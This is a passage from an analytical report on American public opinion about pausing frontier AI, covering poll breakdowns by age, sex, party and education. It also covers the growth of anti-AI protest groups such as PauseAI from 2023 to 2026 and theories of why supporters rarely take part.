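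Morning Consult, however, found no age gap on whether AI might pose an existential threat. "Existential threat" is vaguer than YouGov's "the end of the human race on Earth", and some older people may have understood it as a threat to jobs or to a familiar way of life. Morning Consult's questionnaire had also already mentioned that Elon Musk and others wanted a pause, which might have raised concern among older people. But YouGov's first poll mentioned the pause letter before asking about extinction and still found the gap. The difference in wording is the likelier explanation, but the two companies' panels may also have differed.

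Across the polls, older people were more supportive of a pause. In Morning Consult's poll, 30% of people aged 18 to 34 opposed one, compared with 12% of people aged 65 and over. Support was weakest among adults born in 1997 or later, of whom 37% supported a pause and 38% opposed it, but this group had only 251 people, so neither side clearly led. Among millennials, the next generation up, 58% were in favour. When Rethink Priorities asked about the CAIS statement in June, people aged 18 to 24 were again the most likely to disagree, although a majority of them agreed.

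Young people's greater use of AI explains little of their lower support for a pause. Among people with an opinion, 70% of those who had used AI in the past month favoured a pause, compared with 75% of those who hadn't. About 49% of people aged 18 to 34 had used it, compared with 12% of the oldest group. That difference in use would account for only about two points of the 22-point age gap in support among people with an opinion. Optimism about AI, which was associated with opposition to a pause in Rethink's poll, may have mattered more.

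In YouGov's poll, young people were the most afraid of extinction but the least willing to support the pause meant to prevent it, which was awkward for a campaign.

### Men, women and people without an opinion

Rethink found that women were more likely than men to support a pause, and that men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose one. Morning Consult found the reverse on support, with 61% of men and 51% of women in favour. The polls differ mostly because of how many people gave no opinion. In Morning Consult's poll, 30% of women and 16% of men chose "don't know / no opinion". Rethink also offered a neutral option, and only 4% of its respondents said they didn't know. Among the people who gave Morning Consult an opinion, men and women supported a pause equally.

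The table repeats this calculation for other groups in Morning Consult's poll.

| Group | People | For a pause | Against | No opinion | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,203 | 56% | 21% | 23% | 73% |
| Men | 1,071 | 61% | 23% | 16% | 73% |
| Women | 1,128 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 73% |
| Aged 18–34 | 632 | 49% | 30% | 21% | 62% |
| Aged 65 and over | 487 | 67% | 12% | 22% | 85% |
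| No college degree | 1,440 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 70% |
| Postgraduate degree | 279 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 80% |
| White | 1,700 | 58% | 19% | 22% | 75% |
| Black | 283 | 48% | 24% | 28% | 67% |
| Weekly AI users | 355 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 69% |
| No AI use in the past month | 1,471 | 52% | 18% | 30% | 75% |

Other evidence shows women's support for caution more clearly. Women in Rethink's poll expected less good from AI than men did and were more likely to want a federal regulator. They were also more doubtful that AI would surpass human intelligence, so their support for a pause probably didn't depend on expecting a superhuman machine. Pew also found that men were more positive than women about AI's effects in particular areas.

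Well-educated people were more favourable to both AI and a pause. In Pew's survey, 46% of college graduates thought AI did more to help than to hurt doctors in giving good care, compared with 32% of other adults. But graduates were more negative about AI's effect on privacy, where 59% thought it did more harm, compared with half of other adults. In Morning Consult's poll, support for a pause rose with education, though much less when people without an opinion are left out. Support also rose with income, from 50% among households earning under $50,000 to 66% among those earning $100,000 or more. These results are a reason for a campaign not to assume that its natural supporters were people who felt left behind by technology.

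Among people who had an opinion, AI users and non-users were also about equally likely to be concerned. In Morning Consult's poll, 70% of weekly users and 60% of non-users were concerned about an existential threat. Non-users were more likely to have no opinion, but no more likely to be unconcerned. With those who had no opinion excluded, 74% of weekly users and 73% of non-users were concerned.

Careless answers may have produced some of the link between AI use and concern. If the poll listed answers in the same order as its tables, a person who clicked the first answer to every question would be recorded as using AI several times a day, being very concerned and strongly supporting a pause. Almost all of the nine-point gap between users and non-users was in the share who were "very concerned", which was 42% for users and 34% for non-users. If 30 of the 355 weekly users had answered this way,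 removing them would reduce the gap to about three points. YouGov's 26-point gap is too large to dismiss so easily, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT frightened people, because frequent users in its poll were also more concerned about some of the other threats.

### Race, religion and work

Results for small groups call for more caution than national totals. Morning Consult's poll included 54 students, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction for that group. Someone who checks 60 comparisons between groups should expect about three to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

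In Morning Consult's poll, Black adults were ten points less likely than white adults to support a pause, partly because more Black adults had no opinion. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Black Americans were somewhat more supportive of slowing AI than Asian Americans, the group to which all others were compared. Only about 70 people in that sample were Asian American, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, so all of the survey's racial comparisons depend on their answers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the comparison groups differ, but neither supports a firm conclusion about which communities were most worried.

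Evangelical Christians were more concerned about AI than other Christians in one poll, but slightly less concerned than non-evangelicals in another. NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds* reports, apparently from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, that 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, compared with 24% of other Christians. Morning Consult found strong concern about an existential threat among 36% of evangelicals and 40% of the people it classed as non-evangelical. Greater concern among evangelicals would have interested a campaign, since churches already have buildings, members and weekly meetings.

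Support for a pause differed little by employment status. It was 59% among private-sector employees, 54% among government employees and 61% among retired people. It was 49% among unemployed people, more than a third of whom had no opinion. These categories are too broad to show what translators or illustrators thought. But they suggest that worry about jobs had not yet made a large section of the workforce the pause's main supporters, since retired people, who had no job to lose, were at least as favourable as either group of employees.

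### Party

In three polls from 2023, concern about AI was common in both parties, and Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters, says that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. NTD reports a larger difference, with 70% of 2020 Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters seeing a threat to humanity. Morning Consult found almost no partisan difference in concern about an existential threat (65% and 64%).

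Republicans and Democrats differed more over what to do about AI than over how concerned they were. Rethink Priorities found little difference between the parties on a pause but more support among Democrats for a federal regulator. Morning Consult similarly found that 61% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats supported a pause, while 56% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported an international agreement on the use of AI.

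Rethink suggested that some people may have imagined a voluntary pause. If so, the cross-party agreement may have depended partly on leaving enforcement open. But a law to halt training runs would have needed an agency to inspect data centres and punish violations.

Republicans and Democrats also differed over which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. In Rethink's April poll, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which many of them already knew as the subject of another movement's warnings.

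By 2026 a clear partisan gap had appeared. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The party gaps on a pause in the 2023 polls were all much smaller than this 22-point gap. The questions are different, so the change can't be measured exactly, and a single poll can't show whether the gap opened in 2025 or in the months before the election. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise the pace of AI under a president of their own party, so the gap may partly reflect loyalty to Trump.

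Even so, a majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. A campaign about human control in 2026 could still have appealed to both parties, while one about data centres' effects on the environment would have appealed to more Democrats than Republicans.

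### What predicted support better than demographics

Age, gender and political orientation were weak predictors of people's views. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 1,099 responses to the 2023 AIMS supplement to test what predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms. They started with age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI, which together explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans.

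Older people and women supported both policies more, and conservatives supported bans somewhat more, but these effects were all small. Education had no detectable effect on support for either policy, which is another reason to give little weight to the education gap in Morning Consult's poll.

Bullock and colleagues then added trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, which raised the share of variation explained to between 20% and 28%. Adding perceived risk from AI raised it to 46% for both policies. They measured perceived risk with four statements, one about extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. On scales from 1 to 7, people who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about three quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI, after controlling for the other factors in the analysis.

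People who think AI is dangerous predictably want to restrain it, but the survey format may have exaggerated the relationship. All four statements about risk and all three about bans were worded so that agreement meant concern, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would have raised both scores. This tendency would have affected support for slowing AI less, because one of those three statements was worded the other way round, and perceived risk did predict support for slowing AI less strongly than support for bans. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for such distortions and found no sign of a serious problem, but they acknowledged that the check was not definitive. A survey taken at one time also cannot show that perceiving a risk causes people to support a policy.

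People who trusted government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), because they mostly trusted the companies too. They were more supportive of restrictions, as the paper reports, only when compared with people who had equal trust in companies and in AI. A campaigner who sought out people who trusted government would therefore have met many who were content to leave AI to its developers. More likely supporters were people who distrusted the companies but thought that government could control them, but such people were uncommon.

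### Local officials and AI researchers

Local elected officials in the US moved in the same direction as the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

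The officials had also become gloomier. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected them to be bad. In 2023, 22% expected good effects and 55% expected bad ones. Most of the officials were Republicans, more than seven in ten were men and about 70% were born in 1965 or earlier, so they weren't representative of the country. But the same kinds of people answered the same questions in both years, so the change is fairly convincing.

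As with the public, party made more difference to the officials' views on policy than to their expectations of AI's effects. Hatz and colleagues asked about rules for privacy, hiring and safety but not about a pause, so their results don't show whether officials would have supported the letter's demand. A typical county commissioner in 2023 would probably have agreed that AI needed rules, but most of the officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them.

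It is unclear whether AI researchers were less worried than the public. Hatz and colleagues, summarising earlier surveys, note that researchers saw a real possibility of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and that experts broadly supported regulation and safety measures. In one study comparing American voters with AI experts, both groups favoured regulation, but the voters considered large-scale risks more likely and more severe.

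Numerical estimates also suggest that the public was more pessimistic than AI researchers, though they are less reliable evidence. Rethink compared the public's median estimate of a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 with a collection of expert estimates, in which the median for AI researchers was around 5% to 10%. The public's figure depends so much on the answer options that the true difference may be smaller or nonexistent. Opponents of a campaign could say that researchers were less pessimistic than the public, but not that researchers dismissed the danger.

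### Beyond the United States

These differences are all between groups of Americans, so they don't show which countries were more concerned. Bullock and colleagues expected opinion to vary widely between countries, because cultures associate AI with different things, and they called for similar surveys elsewhere. The message experiments with Dutch and British participants can't be used to compare countries either, because they used online volunteers rather than representative samples.

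Comparing countries is also harder than comparing groups within one. The word for "concerned" may be stronger in one language than in another, and people in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement they hear. In countries where fewer people are online, an internet poll mostly reaches educated and urban people. A difference of a few points between two countries would therefore mean very little, even with large samples and the same questionnaire.

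Opinion outside the United States still mattered to the campaign, because Google DeepMind was in London and a pause by American companies alone would have left developers elsewhere free to continue. In Morning Consult's poll, 59% of Americans supported an international agreement on the use of AI and 58% supported one on its governance, slightly more than supported a pause. Their support could help persuade the US government to negotiate, but a poll of Americans couldn't show whether people in Britain, France or China would put the same pressure on their own governments.

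### The material for a coalition

Americans who supported a pause closely resembled the country as a whole. In Morning Consult's poll, 43% of supporters were Democrats, 32% Republicans and 25% independents, compared with 42%, 30% and 29% of the full sample. People aged 65 and over made up 26% of supporters and 22% of the sample.

Strong support for a pause varied a little more with ideology. 41% of conservatives and 34% of liberals strongly supported one, but only 19% of moderates did, and a third of moderates had no opinion. The people most likely to campaign for a pause therefore often disagreed with each other on most other political issues.

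This even spread of concern would have helped in a referendum, or in a legislature where a bill needs votes from both parties. It also meant that no party leader in 2023 had to oppose a pause to please their own voters. But it made building an organisation harder. Climate campaigners could recruit among Democrats and had a party that needed their votes, while supporters of an AI pause had no equivalent. The age group that most favoured a pause had the least to lose at work, and no church, profession or community stood out for supporting one. Unions had members with a stake in automation, but the polls don't show that working people were especially keen on a pause. A campaign against frontier AI would have had to recruit supporters one by one, or persuade existing organisations to adopt a cause that their members supported about as much as everyone else did.

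## Protests and campaigns against AI labs

The groups that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023 were new and very small, and most of their members already worked in technology or on AI safety. Reporters counted two people at one of their first protests and five at another. By 2026, marches against AI were drawing hundreds of people, many of whom came because of jobs, art or a data centre near their home.

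### PauseAI and the protests of 2023

Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old Dutchman who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. A talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had first made him worry about AI, and the release of ChatGPT prompted him to act. PauseAI's *About Us* dates the founding to May, in Utrecht, while Volpicelli, writing on 24 May, put the launch a month earlier. The group began on the messaging service Discord, where it soon had about 140 members. Meindertsma stepped back from his firm to work on PauseAI full-time. The group wanted AI companies to stop releasing ever more powerful systems and governments to sign a treaty on AI. Unlike the pause letter, it did not limit the halt to six months.

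The first protest on PauseAI's list took place outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 to 22 May. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, found two campaigners there, with a banner and a stall offering academic papers and chocolate brownies. They were Alistair Stewart, a master's student, and Joseph Miller, an AI research engineer. The organisers had hoped for up to 30 people. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quoted Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, as saying there had been "just the two of us". A few more people may have come on the other days.

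In its own history, PauseAI nevertheless describes the Brussels protest of 23 May as its first public action, perhaps because Stewart had organised the London one. PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft's office because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The group asked governments, especially the EU, to hold a summit on AI's risks and to pause development until they were ready. Five people came, and both Politico and Euronews covered the protest, which suggests that a new kind of protest could easily attract press that spring. Anyone who saw only the headlines could have imagined a much larger campaign.

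| Date in 2023 | Place | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May | Google DeepMind, London | 2 (Foot) |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | None given |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 (Volpicelli) |
| 3 June | United Nations, New York | None given |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | None given |
| 29 September | Meta, San Francisco | None given |
| 21 October | Cities in eight countries | None given |
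| 1 November | Bletchley Park | None given |

The dates come from PauseAI's list of protests, which doesn't give headcounts. The list includes six more protests from the same period, in London, Melbourne and the Netherlands, for a total of 14. Eight took place before the end of June, and from August there was only about one a month.

Unlike the other protests, the one outside Meta's San Francisco office aimed to stop the company from letting the public download its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The call to attend, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, argued that anyone with the weights could remove a model's safety measures. PauseAI lists the protest as not officially its own. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* quotes a report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum confirming that protesters gathered there. The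 report adds that other people considered openness the only way to make AI trustworthy. Unlike a pause, which would have slowed every leading lab, this demand would not have affected OpenAI or Google, because neither released its leading models' weights.

PauseAI planned its most ambitious protest of the year for 21 October, less than two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. PauseAI (2023) announced simultaneous events in eight countries and expected the largest ever protest for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". Judging by the two known headcounts, a few dozen people would have been enough to set that record. PauseAI cited polls in which over 70% of people wanted to slow AI down, and asked why no government had drafted a law to do so. It blamed lobbying, saying that politicians were mostly meeting the companies' chief executives. Low salience explains the lack of legislation at least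 as well, since few voters were pressing politicians about AI.

The campaign did not win a pause. Within six months of the Brussels protest, governments did hold a summit on AI's risks, which was one of PauseAI's demands. But the CAIS statement, with its famous signatories, is much more likely to have influenced that decision than a protest by five people. According to PauseAI's announcement, Matt Clifford, who represented the British prime minister in preparing the summit, had already called a pause premature and did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls".

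According to *Go mobilize*, PauseAI and another group, the Campaign for AI Safety, both wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4. *Go mobilize* also describes considerable uncertainty among campaigners about which strategies and messages to use. A third group, Align the World, organised the October protest in Ottawa.

### Signatures and attendance

Far more people signed letters than protested. By FLI's count, 31,810 people signed the pause letter, more than 6,000 for each person at the Brussels protest. The comparison is a little unfair, because people could sign from anywhere, but few signatories abroad could easily travel to Belgium for a lunchtime protest. Still, if even 1% of signatories had attended a protest near their home, there would have been about 318 protesters, roughly as many as at the London march of February 2026.

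A signature is weaker evidence of support than attendance at a protest, mainly because signing is so much easier. Signing takes a minute at home, while protesting takes an afternoon and means being seen with a placard by strangers and possibly colleagues. Someone willing to do that probably cares about the issue more than about most other things they could have done that day. Signatures and poll answers don't show that level of concern.

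Signatures are harder to interpret and check than attendance at a protest. A reporter can count a small crowd, but some people added false names to the pause letter before its launch. Several genuine signatories doubted that the pause was the right step. Few people bother to withdraw their names, so a total from March is weak evidence of how many still cared in November, whereas protest organisers have to persuade people to turn up each time.

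The people who signed the letters had a standing that the protesters lacked. A legislator might pay more attention to Geoffrey Hinton's signature on a one-sentence statement than to a thousand unknown marchers. But the letters are evidence of support among experts and executives, and a mass movement needs support from the general public.

### The five tests in 2023

The 2023 campaign was clearly too small to be a mass movement, though the missing headcounts leave some room for doubt. The October protest presumably drew many more than five people in total, but even 50 people in each of the eight countries would have made a total of only 400, while the cause reportedly had the support of over 70% of the public.

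It also lacked breadth. Meindertsma told Volpicelli that most members had a background in AI safety or worked in tech. Of the five people in Brussels, one worked for the Existential Risk Observatory and another was a robotics student. One of the two at DeepMind was an AI engineer. The plan for the London protest included recruiting outside a conference of effective altruists, a community with close ties to AI safety. This was a sensible way to find sympathisers, but it would not reach new parts of society. There is no sign that unions, churches or parents' groups took part in 2023.

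PauseAI did better on duration. Fourteen protests in less than six months were a sustained effort that went beyond a one-time letter. But the test requires action over months and years, and in November 2023 nobody could know whether the group would last through the winter, especially since protests had slowed after July. PauseAI eventually passed, because it was still holding protests three years later.

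The campaign had the beginnings of a network. It included more than one group and could find organisers in several countries, though its 140 Discord members would average fewer than 20 per country. It could also reach officials. Meindertsma had arranged to meet a member of a European commissioner's staff on the day of the Brussels protest, although the meeting was postponed.

The campaign's clearest success was a shared demand. At nearly all the protests, people asked companies or governments to halt the most powerful new models, although the Meta protest fits this pattern less well. In May the London organisers wanted a moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by October PauseAI was asking governments to ban superintelligence. The two demands are compatible, because anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence has an obvious reason to oppose training larger models.

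The campaign of 2023 was a real campaign, and perhaps a small movement, but not a mass movement. It did reasonably well at what a few determined people can do by themselves: agree on a demand, set up groups and keep going for months. It did badly on the size and breadth of its support, which depended on other people joining.

### The charge of a manufactured movement

Some critics doubt that the campaign against AI labs was real. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media, is among those associated with the charge that a small, well-funded network manufactured the alarm about AI. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, applied the word "manufactured" to marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. The T-shirts and robots show that someone planned those marches, but almost every march is planned, so this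 is not evidence that they were manufactured.

The critics are right that the network was small, with the same few organisations and people reappearing throughout 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether news about extinction changed people's minds, and one of the observatory's employees then protested outside Microsoft's office. Jaan Tallinn of Skype had helped to found FLI, so wealthy technologists were close to the centre of the network. Because of these connections, the letter, the polls and the protests were not three independent signs of public alarm.

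Street protest needs much less money than policy work. Policy groups have to fund salaries, research, polls and meetings with legislators, and it is fair to ask whether a few donors have too much influence over which dangers governments hear about. A protest by five people needs little more than placards and train tickets. PauseAI told Volpicelli that no interest groups or sponsors were backing it, but this was the group's own account, early in its life, and doesn't settle who paid for later campaigns. An organiser of the San Francisco protests in September and October 2023 put the cost of each at around $2,000, not counting the organiser's own salary. These were very small sums for a campaign against some of the world's richest companies.

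The low turnout also counts against the charge that a rich network was trying to create the appearance of a popular uprising, since such a network should have been able to turn out more than two people. A more plausible version of the charge is that donors paid for the letters and research that frightened sincere people, some of whom then protested. This may be partly true, but it can't explain most of the public's concern, which was already widespread in Monmouth University's poll two months before the pause letter.

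Campaigners have also had to answer the suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising for AI companies, because it makes their products seem powerful. Miller told Foot in 2026 that it was "totally understandable" for people to suspect a marketing stunt, but that many leading scientists agreed about the risk. The protesters' demand also counts against the suspicion, since a company that wants to sell its next model gains little from people asking the government to stop it from building one.

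### From a dozen protesters to a few hundred

PauseAI's protests spread to more countries before the crowds grew much. The group held protests in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024, a week before the second global AI summit, in Seoul. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported 20 or so people outside a government department in London. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported about a dozen outside OpenAI, with signs urging its engineers to quit. At 20 people per country, the worldwide total would have been 260.

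Tara Steele, one of the London protesters, was a freelance writer whose work AI had already affected. Steele told TIME that demand for freelance work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, but protested mainly out of fear that future models would be far more dangerous. This single case doesn't show how often people who lose work to AI also oppose frontier AI.

PauseAI organised another international protest in February 2025, around the AI summit in France, and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its list of countries. In June it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments and held what it called its biggest protest so far, outside the company's London office. Transformer put the attendance at a few dozen, up from two people outside the same office two years earlier.

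According to UnHerd, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the San Francisco group Stop AI, went on a hunger strike for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. In Tilly's terms, this showed strong commitment, but one person's commitment can't make up for a lack of numbers.

The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger than anything PauseAI had organised before. It went from OpenAI's office through the King's Cross area to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers. Transformer estimated about 300 at the peak and also reported a figure of 500 from PauseAI's partner, Pull the Plug, which counted everyone who came during the day, including people at an assembly after the march. The peak is the better figure for comparing marches, since organisers rarely report how many people came and went.

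PauseAI also called the protest the largest ever specifically about AI, while Transformer called it the largest in Britain. Which protests count as being about AI is partly a matter of definition, particularly when a strike is also about pay or a campaign against a data centre is also about water.

The partnership seems to have brought in new people. Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. The group wanted citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a policy, to make legally binding decisions about AI. Transformer's reporter met a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and a computing graduate who feared extinction. The marchers the reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hadn't been following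 it, though it dominated AI news that week, so the call to attend had evidently reached people outside AI research.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the campaign grew much faster, mainly because of warnings from inside the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who led a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. There were also news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days.

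On 15 September campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) says they demanded stronger safeguards for advanced AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an organiser who believed that AI could cause human extinction within two years. She had interrupted an astrophysics degree to campaign, which few people who tell pollsters they're concerned about extinction would do.

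In the United States, climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions launched an organisation called Irreplaceable in August. It called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October to "Freeze AI Now". The slogan echoed the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which Lovely (2026) recommended as a model in *Freeze AI!*. Irreplaceable's page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. A later version listed 22.

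According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, and about two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200 people, or roughly 55 for each of the 22 partners. Rallies in New York or Los Angeles may have been larger, and a weekday walkout is harder to join than a Saturday march. Even so, an organisation can add its name to a web page without bringing many of its members, so a list of partners, like a list of signatures, can overstate active support.

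PauseAI held a rally on 21 November that it described as its largest to date. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives an attendance of around 1,000 but no source for the figure. It may be the organisers' own, so it deserves less confidence than Transformer's estimate for February. If it is right and at least 20,000 people had signed up in September, at most about one in 20 of the new supporters attended, though many may have lived too far away.

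Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led the March Against the Machines through central London to Downing Street. Both Mills and Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, report hundreds of people, which is too vague to show whether the march was larger than February's.

Miller told Foot that PauseAI's growth had followed an exponential curve. The largest crowds roughly fit this, growing from about 20 people in London in May 2024 to about 1,000 in November 2026. That is a doubling about every five months, though most of the growth came after the middle of 2025. Because it started so small, PauseAI would need about four and a half more years at that rate to match the million people who rallied for the nuclear freeze in 1982. The crowds outside OpenAI's headquarters grew much more slowly, from about a dozen in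 May 2024 to about two dozen at the walkout, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on which protests one chooses.

### Wider demands

As the crowds grew, their demands became more varied. The table gives the main demand at six of the protests.

| Protest | People | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 | A summit on AI's risks, and a pause until governments are ready |
| London, 13 May 2024 | About 20 | A freeze on new frontier models until companies agree to thorough safety tests |
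| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak | Public support for a pause from the labs' chief executives |
| OpenAI in San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | About 24 | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 | A moratorium until advanced AI is verifiably safe and under democratic control |
| London, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI |

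The official demands changed less than the reasons protesters gave for coming. In February a speaker outside Meta's office led chants about whether the crowd trusted technology companies to protect jobs, data and children. Another speaker, who had won a court case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers complained about data centres and their use of water. In October a sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable warned that AI could kill everyone, and also accused the companies of destroying jobs, stealing people's work, damaging the climate and spying on communities.

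By December, concern about frontier AI was one theme among many. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, and listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and pressure on public services among its complaints. One student spoke at the rally about graduating into an economy with widespread unemployment. Education entered the campaign mostly through worries about children and young people's prospects, rather than through a shared demand about AI in classrooms.

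The data centre campaigners had the most specific grievance. Royle reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where a company wanted to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. Another said that hundreds of people had joined public meetings about the plan. If so, a single local dispute had drawn a turnout on the same scale as a national march against AI. At the London rally, an east London campaigner objected to a data centre in Brick Lane because the borough needed housing.

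These newcomers improved the opposition's results on some of the five tests. The opposition had now been protesting for several years, and it had enough separate groups to pass the test of organisation easily, including PauseAI chapters in a dozen countries besides Britain. It was also much broader than in 2023, with nurses' and climate organisations, artists and rural residents taking part, though the small walkout in San Francisco suggests that the organisations' members had not yet followed their leaders in large numbers. The largest rally drew a thousand people, still far too few to pass the test of numbers.

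Irreplaceable also complicates the charge that the movement was manufactured. It went from its launch to rallies at 50 sites in less than three months, which took professional organisers and presumably money. In that respect it was more planned than PauseAI had been in 2023. But it drew on nurses, climate campaigners and civil rights groups that had existed long before it, so its network extended beyond AI safety.

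The coalition's shared demand weakened as more groups joined. Everyone at the December march could agree that technology companies had too much power, but a new site for the data centre might satisfy the Devon residents, and a licensing scheme for copyrighted work might satisfy the illustrators. PauseAI's leaders treated this variety as a strength. Maxime Fournes, who runs the international group, told the February crowd that people with quite different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". The groups did share that slogan, but the residents and the illustrators could each get what they most wanted without a pause in frontier AI.

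## From agreement to participation

Most people who agree with a campaign do nothing for it, even in famous movements. Between 2002 and 2010, 6% to 7% of people in 16 European countries told the European Social Survey that they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, on any subject, and about a quarter had signed a petition. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, cites these figures and notes that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. The tiny protests of 2023 therefore don't prove that supporters of a pause were insincere. The more important questions are where those supporters dropped out and whether organisers could have kept more of them.

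### The free-rider argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why people stay out of campaigns that would benefit them. His argument concerns goods that benefit everyone once they exist. A law against pollution, for example, cleans the air for people whether or not they lobbied for it. One more campaigner hardly changes the chance of getting the law, so a self-interested person can stay at home and enjoy the clean air if others succeed, which economists call free riding.

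A self-interested person takes part only if p × b is greater than c, where p is how much their presence raises the chance of success, b is what success is worth to them, and c is the cost of going. Suppose a pause in AI development were worth $1,000 to each American adult, and one extra protester raised the chance of a pause by one in ten million. The protester's expected gain would be a hundredth of a cent, which is less than the bus fare to the protest.

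Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a benefit or penalty that depends on taking part. A union might offer its members legal help, for example, or make life unpleasant for people who work through a strike. A campaign to pause frontier AI had almost no such incentives. If a pause made the world safer, it would do so for everybody, including people who had not taken part.

Olson's argument is weaker for people who care about others. With the same invented figures, a protester who counted the gain to all 260 million American adults would value going at $26,000. Many of the first AI protesters said they were acting for humanity, so the argument explains their behaviour poorly. It may still explain why people who mainly wanted safety for themselves left the work to others.

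Klandermans describes several other objections. Olson's model is much better at explaining why people stay at home than why anyone goes. Selective incentives also cost money, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out that raising it is itself a collective task that people can leave to others. The model also assumes that people decide alone, although they talk to friends, feel solidarity and have to face those friends if they break a promise to come. Long-term activists often know that they are giving everyone else a free ride, and carry on because they think nobody else will do the work.

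A study of residents around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in March 1979, shows that free riding can leave much non-participation unexplained. Residents set up an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up, but only 13% of the people who agreed with those goals took part. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* calls the other 87% free riders, but only 5% of them gave a free rider's reason, that others could do the job. Another 26% didn't know the organisation existed, 8% said nobody had invited them, and 18% mentioned family and personal matters, which may sometimes have been a polite excuse. People can't choose to leave the work to an organisation they have never heard of, so at least a quarter of those who didn't take part were not free riding in Olson's sense.

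### The Dutch peace demonstration

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, including 464 cruise missiles. EBSCO's *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons* describes how long-lived organisations and dozens of professional organisers helped to build a peace movement in response. About 400,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam in 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague on 29 October 1983. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema published a study of the Hague demonstration in 1987.

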